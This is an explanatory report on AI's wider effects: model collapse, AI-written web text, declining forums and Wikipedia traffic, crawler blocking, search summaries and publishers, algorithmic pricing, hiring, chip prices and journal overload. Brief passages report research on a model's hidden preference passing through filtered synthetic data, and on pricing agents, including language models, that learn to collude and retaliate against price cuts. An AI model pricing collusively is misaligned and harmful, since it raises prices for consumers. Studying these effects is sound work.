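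The human-written web remains available after a model is trained, so *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares replacing training data with model output to adding that output to the existing data. The researchers trained sequences of small language models on a collection of children's stories. When each model's output replaced the previous training set, prediction error rose over the generations. When they added the output to the existing data, error stayed level or fell. To check whether the larger dataset alone explained this, they also tried replacing the data with a fully synthetic dataset that grew at the same rate. Those models still got worse, though more slowly, which suggests that the original data matter. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment doesn't test whether models keep the variety of human writing.

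Gerstgrasser and colleagues derived the reason in a simple regression model. Because each generation's output is a shrinking share of a growing dataset, generation i adds error in proportion to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never passes 1.65, so the total error stays within that multiple of the first model's error. If the dataset grows but contains only synthetic data, generation i adds error in proportion to 1/i, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, though very slowly. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves the stronger result that, in linear regression, error diverges with probability 1 when new data replaces the old, and that keeping all the data almost surely prevents this.

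Models can still lose quality when their error is bounded. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated their test with models that generate faces, the error rose slowly even when they kept all the data. Later generations still produced both men and women but seemed to have stopped producing details such as glasses. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) shows that training on a mixture with a fixed share of synthetic data keeps the error above a certain floor, because the synthetic data differ from the real data. It also shows that training in two stages instead removes the floor.

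### Which experiment resembles real training?

Researchers often disagree about whether a model has collapsed because they define "collapse" differently. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because the error had risen at all. Gerstgrasser and colleagues read the same graph as evidence against collapse because they use the word only for error that keeps growing. Even in the OPT-125m experiment, according to Schaeffer and colleagues, perplexity levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

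Schaeffer and colleagues think real training is much closer to adding new data to old than to replacing the old data. Developers already hold large collections of human text from before the chatbots, and their datasets have grown quickly. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. They predict no catastrophic rise in error, but they expect models to lose some rare material and can't say how much. That could hurt minority groups, whose language and experience are rarer in the data. Schaeffer helped write both papers, so the forecast relies partly on its own author's earlier results.

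Xie and Hu (2026) are more pessimistic in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, writing that even a small share of synthetic data can cause collapse and that recovery is then nearly impossible. Recovery may be impossible for a chain of models that can learn only from its own output, but a developer who still has the old data can train a new model on it.

The smallest share of human data that keeps training stable is an open question, according to *Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026). The paper derives a new guarantee because an earlier lower bound can become meaningless for models with very many dimensions.

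Whether synthetic data harms a model also depends on what the model is compared with. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if it does much worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. But a developer who has run out of natural text can't train that second model, and adding synthetic text may well be better than training on less data. Developers also add synthetic text on purpose, for example by having a model rewrite web pages as tutorials, one of the methods in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026).

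Synthetic data can also pass a model's traits on to models trained on it. Xie and Hu describe an experiment in which researchers gave a model a preference for owls, had it generate data unrelated to owls, and trained the original version of the model on those data. That version came to prefer owls too, even though the researchers had filtered the data. The effect disappeared when the two models had different origins, which should limit it on the open web, where text comes from many models. The risk is greater when a developer trains a new model on the output of an older, related one.

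### How much of the web is AI-written?

The danger to future models depends on how much AI text is on the web and where it appears. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI had written or edited text on about 24% of web pages in August 2026, but the share varied widely by kind of page. It was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages without any English. On .com sites it was 29.5%, and on .gov and .edu sites about 6%. They also ranked sites by PageRank, a score that rises when well-linked sites link to a site. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages on the most central sites and 27.5% on the least central, which include small businesses, clubs and personal pages. The overall share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since.

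In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English pages in July 2026. They used the same public archive, Common Crawl, and one of the same detectors, but did not correct the share of flagged pages for the detector's errors.

That correction probably can't explain the whole gap. In 2021, before ChatGPT, the detector flagged about 1% of .com pages in the samples, so its false-positive rate must be about 1%. For a true share of 32.8% to produce a flagged share of 10%, the detector would have to catch only about 28% of AI text. The two studies probably also counted different things. Visokay and colleagues included pages that AI revised and left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text, while Bestvater and colleagues looked for AI writing or substantial editing.

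Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in more than a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release. *Five Percent*, by the marketing agency Graphite, covers only English articles and list-style articles, from a random sample of 55,400 web addresses. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), Graphite found that mainly AI-generated articles made up 35.9% of new ones within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two years, and have stayed at around half since early 2025. The AI-generated share of all pages can keep rising while the share of new articles holds steady, because new pages dilute the older ones, many of which predate ChatGPT. But this doesn't explain why the rise has sped up. Other kinds of page may be catching up, or owners may be using AI to rewrite existing pages.

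Developers filter web crawls before training on them and can give more weight to sites they trust, so a training set differs from the raw crawl. The best-connected sites also have the least AI text, which should help limit how much ends up in training data. Filters still miss some bad text. Some site owners deliberately feed crawlers machine-generated nonsense, and *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found a page of it in FineWeb, a public training dataset.

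### Fewer questions on Stack Overflow

Programmers answer each other's questions for free on Stack Overflow, and the site's archive became a standard source of training data. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) estimated that activity on the site fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) summarises the research as finding that posts about the most widely used programming languages fell the most, and that newer users left while experienced ones mostly stayed.

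The questions have also become more advanced. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used an AI system to sort 54,600 questions from 2020 to 2025 by difficulty. Basic questions made up about 33% of the total before ChatGPT and 6.7% three years after it, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%. The fall in basic questions was steepest on topics that already had many questions on the site, where models have had the most to learn from. Han and colleagues repeated their topic analysis for 2019 to 2022 and found no similar shift, which is evidence against a trend that was already under way.

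These figures are shares, so the number of advanced questions could have fallen even as their share grew. Suppose the site received 1,000 questions a week, of which 150 were advanced, and the total fell to 250. If 53.8% of those were advanced, there would be about 135, fewer than before. The figures show that easy questions declined fastest, but not whether people now ask more hard questions than before.

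Losing easy questions may not matter much, because many beginners' questions already have an answer on the site, and a chatbot gives it faster and without criticizing anyone for not searching first. The loss is more concerning for new tools, where nobody has written the easy answers yet.

AI also doesn't explain all the problems on these sites. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) studies a sister site for programmers who work with the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Questions there fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, and the median wait for a first answer rose from 3.35 to 12.83 hours. But the site was losing its experts well before ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. Users with the highest reputation scores wrote 53.5% of accepted answers in 2020 and 10.9% in 2022. The number of questions also depends on how many people are building on Ethereum,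 which has its own booms and busts.

The Ethereum study also tested whether AI assistants had drawn away the easy questions. If they had, the remaining questions should lean towards the kinds of task that had always fared worst on the site, but across 22 kinds of task they did not. This doesn't refute Han and colleagues, since a question can be hard for reasons other than its topic, but it suggests that the pattern on Stack Overflow may not hold on smaller sites. Ibrahim and Zaki's null result for practical advice on Reddit also shows that not every kind of forum shrank.

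The answers that people still post are changing too. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) found that words typical of language models became more common in answers across Stack Overflow's wider family of sites after ChatGPT's release, especially on sites with a lot of code. The rise also appeared among 9,573 people who had answered regularly both before and after, so newcomers pasting in chatbot answers can't account for all of it. These regulars may be using AI to write, or they may have picked up its phrases from reading its output. Either way, developers are probably wrong to treat these answers as purely human text.

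### Wikipedia's readers and editors

Wikipedia has lost readers to AI, but the measured loss is modest. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate a loss of about 5%, or roughly 100 million fewer visits a month from search engines to the English edition. That is about 1% of monthly page views across all of Wikipedia, which receives more than 130 billion a year.

Their data also show how easy it is to overestimate AI's effect. Average search traffic to the English articles they compared with German ones was 15.7% lower in the eight months after Google launched its AI summaries than in the five months before. Traffic to the matching German articles fell by 10.8%, although Google had not yet made the summaries standard in Germany. Most of the English fall therefore had a cause other than the summaries, perhaps the time of year, since the earlier months were in winter and spring. AI may still have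 caused part of the shared fall, because Germans were using chatbots too.

Evidence on chatbots themselves is less certain. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite Lyu and colleagues (2025), who found that popular articles lost more views after ChatGPT's release if they resembled its output. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026), a study of 25 years of English Wikipedia, describes the research on page views as only loosely suggesting a decrease. It also cites a study that found minor drops in some scientific topics, though the role of language models was uncertain.

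Future models depend more on people editing articles than on people reading them. Lyu and colleagues found weaker evidence of a fall in editing than of a fall in reading. Editors may still be tending the articles, or it may be too early to tell. Editors start out as readers, so a fall in readers today could reduce the number of new editors years from now, though nobody has yet measured such a delay. In interviews, editors and other experts said that AI writing tools could make editing more productive, but could also spread misinformation and damage the way editors work together.

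### Crawlers and closed sites

Crawlers can cost a site money even if it loses no readers. Every request uses bandwidth and processing time, whether it comes from a person or a program. People mostly request a few popular pages, which a site can keep ready to send, but a crawler may request everything, including old pages that the server has to build from scratch. On a volunteer project, donors pay for this. Server logs are private, so outsiders can't see how much traffic crawlers cause, but they have a much better record of how site owners respond.

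Websites usually respond to AI crawling by adding a line to robots.txt, a public file that states which crawlers should stay away. Longpre and colleagues (2024) audited the sites behind several large training datasets. *terms.txt* (2026) reports that they found almost no restrictions on AI crawlers in April 2023. A year later, restrictions covered more than 5% of all tokens in those datasets and more than a quarter of the tokens from the best-maintained sites. Terms of service restricted 45% of one dataset, C4, and often contradicted the same site's robots.txt. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) reports that most decisions by news publishers to block AI crawlers came in the second half of 2023.

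*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) has newer counts, from August and September 2025. It found that 10.6% of the million most popular sites and 25.2% of the top thousand fully blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler. Anthropic's and Google's training crawlers were each blocked by about 9% of the million. Site owners were more willing to admit crawlers that fetch pages for AI search, which might send readers back to their sites. Only 6.0% blocked Perplexity's, for example.

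These blocks change the mix of text that remains open. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites in May 2025. It found that 60.0% of the reputable sites blocked at least one AI crawler, versus 9.1% of the misinformation sites. A developer who obeyed every robots.txt file and did nothing else would collect a worse sample of the news than in 2022. The study does not show that models have become less accurate as a result, and developers can compensate by filtering out unreliable sites or paying for reliable ones.

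Some news outlets admit one company's crawler under a licence and block the others, and OpenAI signed a partnership with Stack Overflow in 2024. Under such deals, the text reaches only models whose developers can pay. Owners who want to be found may feel they have little choice about admitting crawlers, and obeying robots.txt is voluntary. *terms.txt* therefore argues that robots.txt is a statement of preference that people are trying to use as a licensing system.

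### Do models weaken the sources they learn from?

If people ask a model instead of visiting the forum or encyclopedia it learned from, that source may decay and leave later models with less to learn from. Researchers have good evidence for the first part of this process. Developers did train models on Stack Overflow and Wikipedia, and chatbots very probably caused some of the fall in questions on Stack Overflow. The evidence that chatbots have reduced editing on Wikipedia is much weaker. None of the pages and studies that measure these losses show that the losses have made a later model worse. Models have kept improving as AI text on the web has grown, although they might have improved faster with better data.

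The loop may also partly correct itself. People still go to forums with questions that models can't answer, and new technology keeps raising more of them. Han and colleagues give the example of Stack Overflow, where the share of questions labelled as being about OpenAI's programming interface rose from 0.008% to 0.150% after ChatGPT's release. AI developers can also learn from their users' conversations, which Shumailov and colleagues expect to become more valuable as AI text spreads.

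To test the rest of the loop, researchers could compare how well models handle programming tools released since 2022 with and without a busy public forum. They would have to control for popularity, since popular tools have more documentation and example code as well as more questions.

Anyone can read an answer on a public forum, including a student with no subscription and a small company training a rival model, but an answer in a private chat reaches only the user and the company that runs the chatbot. If questions move to private chats for good, the largest developers could keep improving their models while the public archive falls out of date, and model scores would not measure that damage.

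## What do AI systems do to markets?

When a chatbot or search engine answers a question, the website that supplied the information may lose a visit. If the site is a business, it then loses money, whether or not later AI models get worse. AI also changes markets for people who never use it. Pricing software may raise petrol prices, a large number of AI-polished applications can keep a good applicant from getting a job, and data centres compete with phone makers for memory chips.

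### Search summaries and publishers

Google's AI Overviews draw on text from other people's websites. Publishers earn money from visits by showing adverts or selling subscriptions, so they earn nothing when a reader is satisfied with the summary and doesn't click through.

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses the browsing records of 900 American adults in March 2025. Pew reran their 68,879 different Google searches in April, and 18% produced an AI summary. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits when a summary appeared and 15% when none did. They clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits where one appeared. They ended their browsing session after 26% of pages with a summary and 16% of pages without one.

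Differences in the kinds of searches probably explain part of this gap, since Google showed a summary for 8% of one- or two-word searches and 53% of searches with ten or more words.

Agarwal and Sen avoided this problem in their randomised trial, which found that summaries cut clicks to outside websites by about 38%, compared with the 47% implied by Pew's figures. The loss occurred mainly when the summary was at the top of the page, where users clicked through 0.32 times per search, compared with 0.60 for users whose summary was hidden. When the summary was lower down, the figures were 0.68 and 0.69. This suggests that moving summaries down the page would restore many of the clicks, but Google chooses the position, and the searches where it puts the summary lower may differ in other ways. Clicks on adverts did not change measurably, so Google may keep its income from a search while the publisher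 loses a visit.

Google argues that AI summaries help publishers because, as Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe its position, they make searching easier, which may lead people to search more, and their links send readers to useful pages. Google also says that the visits publishers still get are of higher quality. An earlier Google service, the news aggregator Google News, did send readers to Spanish news sites, whose visits fell when it closed in Spain. But AI summaries may not have the same effect, because they may give readers the whole answer instead of just a headline.

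The trial supports little of Google's case. People who saw summaries did not search more often. In Agarwal and Sen's later account, links inside the summaries produced only about 8% of all clicks, and visitors from pages with summaries stayed no longer on the sites they reached. But the trial lasted two weeks, which is too short to show whether people search more once they are used to getting answers.

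Publishers' own reports range from modest losses to ruinous ones. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a trade survey in which the median publisher's visits from Google search over eight weeks in mid-2025 were down 10% from a year earlier, a smaller fall than the trial found across all searches. It also mentions The Planet D, a travel blog that closed after losing 90% of its traffic. Such cases show how badly a site can suffer, but they have no comparison group, and the worst ones attract the most attention. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* reports that after Google launched its summaries in May 2024, news sites' direct visits kept falling as well as their visits from search. Readers who go straight to a newspaper's website never see a summary, so something else was also driving readers away.

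Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that Wikipedia lost about 100 million visits a month. Wikipedia sells no adverts, but by their rough estimate an advertising-funded site that lost as many visits would lose between $0.9 million and $3.1 million a month, or about one to three cents a visit.

The UK has gone furthest in regulating the summaries. In October 2025 its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which lets the CMA set rules for the company without finding that it broke the law. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), imposed on 3 June, responds to publishers' complaint that they had too little choice over how Google's AI used pages they had made available for search. Google must let publishers withhold whole sections or single pages from its AI summaries and keep their content out of model training, and it may not rank them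 lower for doing so. It must also credit sources clearly and tell publishers how users engage with their content in the summaries. Google has until early March 2027 to comply. *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google will offer the controls worldwide. By 5 November, according to *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule* (Wraight, 2026), the CMA had imposed two requirements on Google search and was still considering a third.

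An opt-out may not bring many readers back. If one newspaper withdraws, Google can write much the same summary from other newspapers' pages, and the reader still has no need to click. Withdrawal hurts Google only if many publishers do it, and each would rather the others went first. The CMA hopes the controls will instead strengthen publishers' position in negotiating payment. Agarwal and Sen warn that this would favour large publishers, which have more bargaining power.

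The European Commission had not ruled on Google's AI Overviews in its open competition investigation by the end of October 2026. It sent publishers a questionnaire about Google's AI opt-out, with answers due on 28 August (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use*). *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) describes new evidence from the feature's launch in France on 22 July and notes that fines can reach 10% of Google's worldwide revenue. A separate decision under the EU's Digital Markets Act fined Google €460 million over nine of its search services but does not cover AI Overviews (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*). The late French launch could support a better study than either side has offered, because researchers could compare French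 news sites with sites in countries that had the summaries a year earlier.

### Pricing software

Competition usually keeps prices down because a seller who undercuts a rival takes its customers. Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. If both charge a high price, each earns €1,000 a day, and if both charge a low price, each earns €600. If only one charges the low price, it earns €1,400 and the other earns €200. On any single day, a station earns more by charging the low price, whatever the other does.

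The stations meet every day, however. Suppose each responds to a price cut by charging the low price from then on. A station that cuts its price gains €400 on the first day and loses €400 on every day after that. If it values each day's profit at a fraction δ of the previous day's, cutting doesn't pay as long as

400 ≤ 400 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 400 × δ ÷ (1 − δ)

which holds whenever δ is at least ½. Any station that cares much about next week will therefore keep its price high. Managers who agree on such a plan break competition law, so the worry is that software could learn it without any agreement.

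Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that simple programs can do so in a simulated market. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a score for each price it could charge in each situation, where the situation is the prices that both sellers charged last time. After every round, the program updates the score of the price it chose:

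new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit earned + δ × best score in the new situation)

Here α sets how fast the program learns. The program usually charges the price with the highest score but sometimes tries another at random, less often over time. The programs could not send each other messages, and nobody told them to cooperate.

The programs ended up charging well above the competitive price. Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale where 0% is the profit under competition and 100% is the profit if the sellers acted as one monopoly. Most results were between 70% and 90%, which would mean a profit of €880 to €960 a day for each petrol station. The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in response, and over the next few rounds both prices returned to roughly their earlier levels. This response looks like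 the threat that keeps prices high in the petrol example.

Critics doubt that this result matters outside the simulation. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, and at one price change an hour, 500,000 rounds would take 57 years. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) examined how the algorithm works and saw no immediate reason for alarm. Other economists have argued that the high prices are partly a mistake, because programs that stop experimenting too early never learn that a lower price would be more profitable. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) adds, in its summary of the debate, that competitors may be able to exploit such programs.

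Language models avoid some of these problems because they need no training in the particular market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave models past prices and profits, along with instructions in ordinary English, and had them compete on price. Within a few hundred rounds, the models were charging more than the competitive price. Small changes to the instructions had a large effect on prices. Agents whose instructions mentioned that a lower price usually sells more units charged less than agents whose instructions stressed protecting long-run profit, although neither version mentioned cooperation. Fish and colleagues traced part of the effect to the models' tendency to avoid starting price wars. In the August 2026 version of the paper, they find similar behaviour in auctions.

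Later experiments give mixed evidence on collusion. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several products to sell and divided the market between them without being told to. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found that prices rose much less when the agents differed, for example in how much they valued future profit or how much data they had. Real competitors differ in these ways, so tests that match two copies of one model probably overstate the risk of collusion. All of these markets are simulations with made-up customers, but agents may soon compete in real ones. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) cites a blueprint Anthropic has published for building shopping and merchant agents with Claude.

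The best evidence from a real market concerns older software. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied German petrol stations, which must report their price changes to a public database. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017, but there was no public list of the stations that bought it, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes or faster responses to rivals. Stations may adopt software because their local market is already changing, so the researchers relied on how widely each station's brand had adopted it elsewhere.

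In the 2020 version of the study, adopting pricing software raised petrol stations' margins by 9% on average, but only for stations with a competitor nearby. In markets with two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted. When both did, margins rose by 28%, starting about a year after the second station adopted, which is consistent with the software needing time to learn. A margin is the gap between the pump price and the wholesale cost, so the percentage rise in the pump price is much smaller. If a station makes 8 cents on a litre that sells for €1.40, a 28% rise in its margin adds about 2 cents, or 1.6% of the price.

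If the software had simply predicted demand better, it should also have raised margins at stations without competitors, but it didn't. Something about competition between the stations must have changed, but the stations need not have colluded by threatening to punish price cuts. Brown and MacKay (2023) showed in a theoretical model that automatic pricing can raise prices even when sellers compete normally. If a rival's software matches every cut within minutes, a station gains almost nothing by cutting. The two stations may also have bought the same company's software, which could have been designed to favour high prices. The study had data on prices but not on the software's code, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

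Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collusion. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* uses "autonomous algorithmic collusion" for any prices above the competitive level that learning software produces without a human plan to collude. Many economists also require a threat of retaliation, and competition law generally requires an agreement or at least some contact between sellers. The German evidence is fairly strong by the first definition and suggestive by the second, but it shows nothing illegal by the third. Drivers pay the same price whichever definition is used, but whether a competition authority can act depends on the definition.

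### Job applications that cost nothing to write

A well-tailored cover letter used to help employers identify good applicants because writing one took effort. Suppose 100 people apply for a job and half of them are good at it. If 40 of the good applicants and 10 of the others write tailored letters, and the employer interviews only those 50 people, 80% of the people interviewed will be good at the job. If AI writes a tailored letter for all 100, the letters no longer help and the figure falls to 50%. Good applicants lose out, including those who never used AI.

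*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies how language models affected hiring on Freelancer.com. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score how closely each application fitted the job advert. Before language models became common, employers would pay considerably more for a worker with a tailored application, but afterwards they would not. Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market and simulated hiring if written applications revealed nothing about ability. In this simulation, workers in the top fifth for ability were hired 19% less often than before language models became common, and those in the bottom fifth were hired 14% more often.

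The change in what employers would pay comes from real data, but the 19% and 14% figures come from the simulation, which assumes that letters have become worthless. If employers still learn something from the letters, the real loss will be smaller.

Cui and colleagues, studying the same site, found that the link between tailored letters and replies from employers weakened by about half, while past reviews became a better predictor of who got hired. A record of reviews is harder to produce than a letter, so this shift should repair some of the damage, but capable newcomers have no reviews. The AI tool also improved the letters of weak writers most, which benefits people whose work is better than their writing.

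An earlier experiment found no harm to employers. Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton gave algorithmic writing help to a random group among nearly half a million job seekers on an online labour market. Those who got help were 8% more likely to find work, and their employers were no less satisfied. The researchers argue that clear writing helps employers see an applicant's ability, so removing errors makes a CV more informative. Their tool mainly corrected what applicants had already written, whereas a chatbot can write the whole letter and tailor it to the advert. Both findings may be right, in which case the effect on employers depends on how much of the letter the applicant still contributes.

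### Jobs for young workers

Three large studies from late 2026 seem to disagree about whether AI is costing young people jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no sign of economy-wide job losses. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young workers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap for young workers has widened steadily since the first version of the study in August 2025.

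The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. In November, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Hiring of young people had fallen in Canada too, including in jobs with little exposure to AI.

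| Study | What it measures | Young workers in exposed jobs | Employment or hiring overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, United States | Number employed, compared with less exposed jobs | 19% gap | No widespread job losses |
| Banque de France | Permanent hiring | Larger fall than in other jobs | No discernible fall in headcount |
| Statistics Canada | Hiring | Fall, but also in less exposed jobs | No broad evidence of a substantial AI effect |

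The studies agree more than the headlines suggest, and none found a large fall in total employment due to AI. Hiring can also fall sharply with little effect on headcount. If a firm with 1,000 staff cuts its annual graduate intake from 50 to 30, its graduate hiring falls by 40%, but its headcount ends the year only 2% lower than it would have been.

The 19% is also a gap between two groups, not the share of jobs lost. Suppose employment of young people in exposed jobs fell from 100 to 95 while employment in other jobs rose from 100 to 117. The first group would be 19% behind, although only 5% of its jobs had disappeared. Some of the growth in the second group might come from graduates who couldn't find work as programmers and took other jobs. In that case, the gap overstates the number of young people without work, though many of those graduates may be in jobs they didn't want.

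The main disagreement is over the cause. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology firms that had hired heavily during the pandemic began to cut back, so young programmers would probably have had a harder time even without AI. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers' hiring in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of November that year, so AI can't explain a decline that started earlier. The Canadian pattern also looks more like a weak market for all young workers. But the original version of the American study found that the gap remained after accounting for shocks that affected a whole firm, so a general squeeze on technology companies would not explain it. The gap has also kept widening well after 2022, though the effects of a one-off correction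 should have faded by then.

Studies of AI and employment also differ in their data. The Stanford employment charts in the SIEPR brief cover only firms that used the same payroll company for five years, so they leave out new firms, which may be hiring young people to work with AI. Researchers also choose their own measures of which jobs are exposed to AI. According to Brookings, a Washington research institute, several prominent studies look for a correlation between such a measure and employment. A study that used records of which firms had adopted AI, and when, would be more convincing because it could compare similar firms with and without AI.

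The evidence so far supports the fairly narrow claim that, in the United States and France, young people's position in the jobs most exposed to AI has worsened relative to other jobs. AI probably caused some of this, but nobody has yet shown how much.

### Memory chips and phone prices

AI can also raise prices for people who have nothing to do with it, by increasing demand for something they need. Data centres and phones both need memory chips, and manufacturers can't quickly build more factories. The market research firm IDC (2025) reported in December that demand from AI data centres was outstripping supply and that memory prices had surged.

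Gangwar (2026), in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, reports that supply agreements and AI orders now take about half of available memory capacity. IDC expects phone shipments to fall 14% in 2026 and another 12.6% in 2027, to 953 million, the lowest since 2012. It expects the average price to rise 16.5% in 2027, to $682. These forecasts have changed since August, when Popal, Jeronimo and Reith (2026), in *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*, predicted a larger fall for 2026 and an average price of $581, up 27.6%.

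An average price can rise because phones cost more or because cheap phones disappear. IDC expects sales of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. Based on its figures for total shipments, their share of the market would fall from about 42% to 19%. If the cheap phones sold in 2025 cost $130 on average, the others must have averaged about $690. At those prices, the change in mix alone would raise the overall average from $455 to about $585, more than half of the forecast rise. The two causes overlap, though, since some phones leave the cheap group only because their price has risen above $200. Either way, the people most affected are those who could afford only a cheap phone, many of whom will keep an old one for longer or go without.

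Data centres affect phone buyers only by outbidding them for memory chips. This is a pecuniary externality, which many economists would not count as a harm in the way they count pollution. Higher prices also give memory makers a reason to expand, which should eventually bring prices down.

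## What happens to institutions when submissions become cheap?

Courts, journals, research funders and public agencies have to read what people send them, and the effort of writing used to keep the amount manageable. Someone with a weak grievance often gave up before finishing the form. The effort was also a sign that the writer was serious, as with cover letters and public comments. Generative AI removes much of the effort of writing, but reading takes as long as before.

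An early example is the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld, which in February 2023 received about five times its usual number of submissions and temporarily closed to new ones (Shah and Levy, 2026, *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*). A flood of submissions also takes staff away from their other work. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe a case that predates chatbots, in which activists sent Maricopa County, Arizona, so many records requests after the 2020 US election that staff had to leave core election work to search for documents. A magazine can stop accepting submissions for a while, but US federal courts can't refuse cases wholesale, and many agencies have a legal duty to process whatever arrives.

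### Why overload comes suddenly

The simplest model of a queue has one office that handles cases one at a time. Cases arrive at random at an average rate λ, and the office can handle μ of them on average, with some taking longer than others. As long as λ is smaller than μ, the average time from a case's arrival to its completion is

mean time = 1 ÷ (μ − λ)

Suppose a tribunal can handle 100 cases a year and receives 80. A case takes 1/20 of a year on average, or about 18 days. At 90 cases a year it takes about 37 days, which people might not notice. At 96 it takes about 91 days. The number of cases has risen by a fifth, but each takes five times as long on average, because the 16 extra cases use up four fifths of the tribunal's spare capacity.

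If arrivals rise by 42%, as they have at one management journal, the tribunal receives 113.6 cases a year and the formula no longer applies. That is 13.6 more cases than the tribunal can decide each year, so after five years the backlog is 68 cases, about eight months' work.

Institutions often respond to more submissions by spending less time on each, so a backlog may never appear. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) gives the condition for proper review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of submissions, L the time each one needs and C the reviewers' total time. When V grows too large, some submissions go unread or all of them are read less carefully. Naito cites evidence that patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application searched less and granted more patents, and that those patents were less likely to be valid.

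If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the staff delays overload by only about 2.6 years (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.3). Naito assumes this steady growth and did not measure it. Growth should slow once most people who want to use AI for a task already do.

### One journal's submissions

The most detailed evidence from inside an institution comes from *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), by four editors of Organization Science, a leading management journal. They analysed all 6,957 first submissions from January 2021 to February 2026 and 10,389 reviews, the 79% that reviewers had typed into the journal's system instead of uploading as PDFs. They used Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, to score the abstract of each submission and the full text of each review. Scoring every full paper would have cost too much, but a check of 230 showed that heavily AI-written abstracts usually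 came with heavily AI-written papers.

Submissions were 42% higher in January 2024–November 2025 than in January 2022–November 2023. The editors describe this as the rise since ChatGPT's release, although the first period includes a year after the release. Over the same years, the number of submissions with little or no AI writing fell, so papers with more AI writing account for all the growth.

That doesn't prove that AI caused the growth, because a paper also moves from one group to the other when an author who would have submitted anyway asks a chatbot to polish the abstract. A second comparison gives better evidence. The editors identified business schools that had published more in top journals after a 2005 ranking began counting such papers, and matched them with schools that had responded less. After ChatGPT's release, annual submissions per school rose by about 1.2 more at the more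 responsive schools than at the others, and the extra submissions were all papers with noticeable AI writing. The editors warn that a school's response to the ranking is a noisy measure of the pressure to publish.

Heavily AI-written papers did badly with editors, who probably did not know which papers they were:

| AI score of the abstract | Submissions since ChatGPT | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
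|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Among papers that had received either a rejection or an invitation to revise, the journal rejected about 88% of the lowest group and 96% of the highest. The overall rejection rates, 84.6% and 87.1%, are closer because they also count papers with neither outcome. These made up nearly 10% of the highest group and were presumably still under review.

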